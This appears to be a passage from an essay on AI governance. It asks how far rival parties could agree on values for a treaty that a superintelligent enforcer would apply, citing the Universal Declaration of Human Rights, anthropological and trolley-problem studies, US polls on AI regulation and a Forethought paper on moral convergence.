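The best-known attempt to write down values that everyone shares is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A commission of 18 states under Eleanor Roosevelt worked on it for nearly two years, and the UN General Assembly adopted it in December 1948 by 48 votes to none. Six communist states, Saudi Arabia and South Africa abstained. The drafters succeeded partly by leaving out their reasons, much as Sunstein would expect. They dropped a phrase saying that nature gives people reason and conscience, and Brazil gave up its proposal to mention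 God. The philosopher Jacques Maritain saw something similar in a UNESCO inquiry of the time, whose members agreed about the rights as long as nobody asked them why.

The states agreed much less about particular cases. Article 3 gives everyone a right to life, and countries with the death penalty voted for it alongside countries that had abolished it. The states took until 1966 to turn the Declaration into binding law, and they produced two treaties instead of one. The United States has ratified only the treaty on civil and political rights, and China only the one on economic, social and cultural rights. The Declaration was also easy to vote for because nobody would enforce it. A, B and C would be far more careful with words that a superintelligence would apply to them.

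The Genocide Convention, which the Assembly adopted one day earlier with no votes against, is closer to a minimal target because it forbids something almost nobody defends. Even so, its definition leaves out the destruction of political groups, which the Soviet Union and several other states refused to include.

Anthropologists have found wide agreement on simple moral rules. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, including returning favours, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting other people's property. In 961 of 962 passages, people regarded the behaviour as good. The exception came from the Chuuk islands in Micronesia, where people admired open theft as a sign of dominance. The finding is encouraging for clauses about property and fair division, but the records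 mostly describe how people should treat members of their own society, and a partition needs rules for how rivals treat each other.

Awad and colleagues (2020) asked 70,000 people in 42 countries when it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save several. In every country, people found it more acceptable to divert a runaway trolley towards one person than to push someone in front of it. This supports limiting the means an enforcer may use. But the countries differed substantially in how readily people accepted either sacrifice, and the parties would need to give the enforcer a number for how much risk to bystanders it may accept.

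Opinion polls about AI show a similar gap. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 97 percent of American adults agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, but they were divided over who should make them. Another 2025 poll, for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that 64 percent of Americans wanted nobody to build superhuman AI, either at all or until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5 percent favoured fast development without regulation. "Controllable" doesn't specify who would be in control, which is the main thing A, B and C disagree about. Both polls covered only the United States.

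People who share a whole moral theory could still disagree about what to aim for. Forethought imagines two people who both come to accept classical utilitarianism, which holds that the best outcome has the greatest total happiness. They would still have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brains or computers produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. Forethought sees no reason to expect them to reach the same answers if no objective facts settle these questions. Its paper *Convergence and compromise* also rejects the argument that present moral agreement is a reason to expect people's views to converge widely. This problem is worse for a merged target, which has to get these details right across the whole future, than for a minimal target, whose clauses apply mainly where the parties meet.

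Before signing, the parties could measure their agreement by writing 1,000 hypothetical disputes and asking each government how the enforcer should rule. If the governments agreed on 950, the treaty would need to include answers to the other 50 or a procedure for deciding them. But the disputes that later arise won't be a random sample of the 1,000, because a party that wants more than its share will look for cases on which the others disagree.
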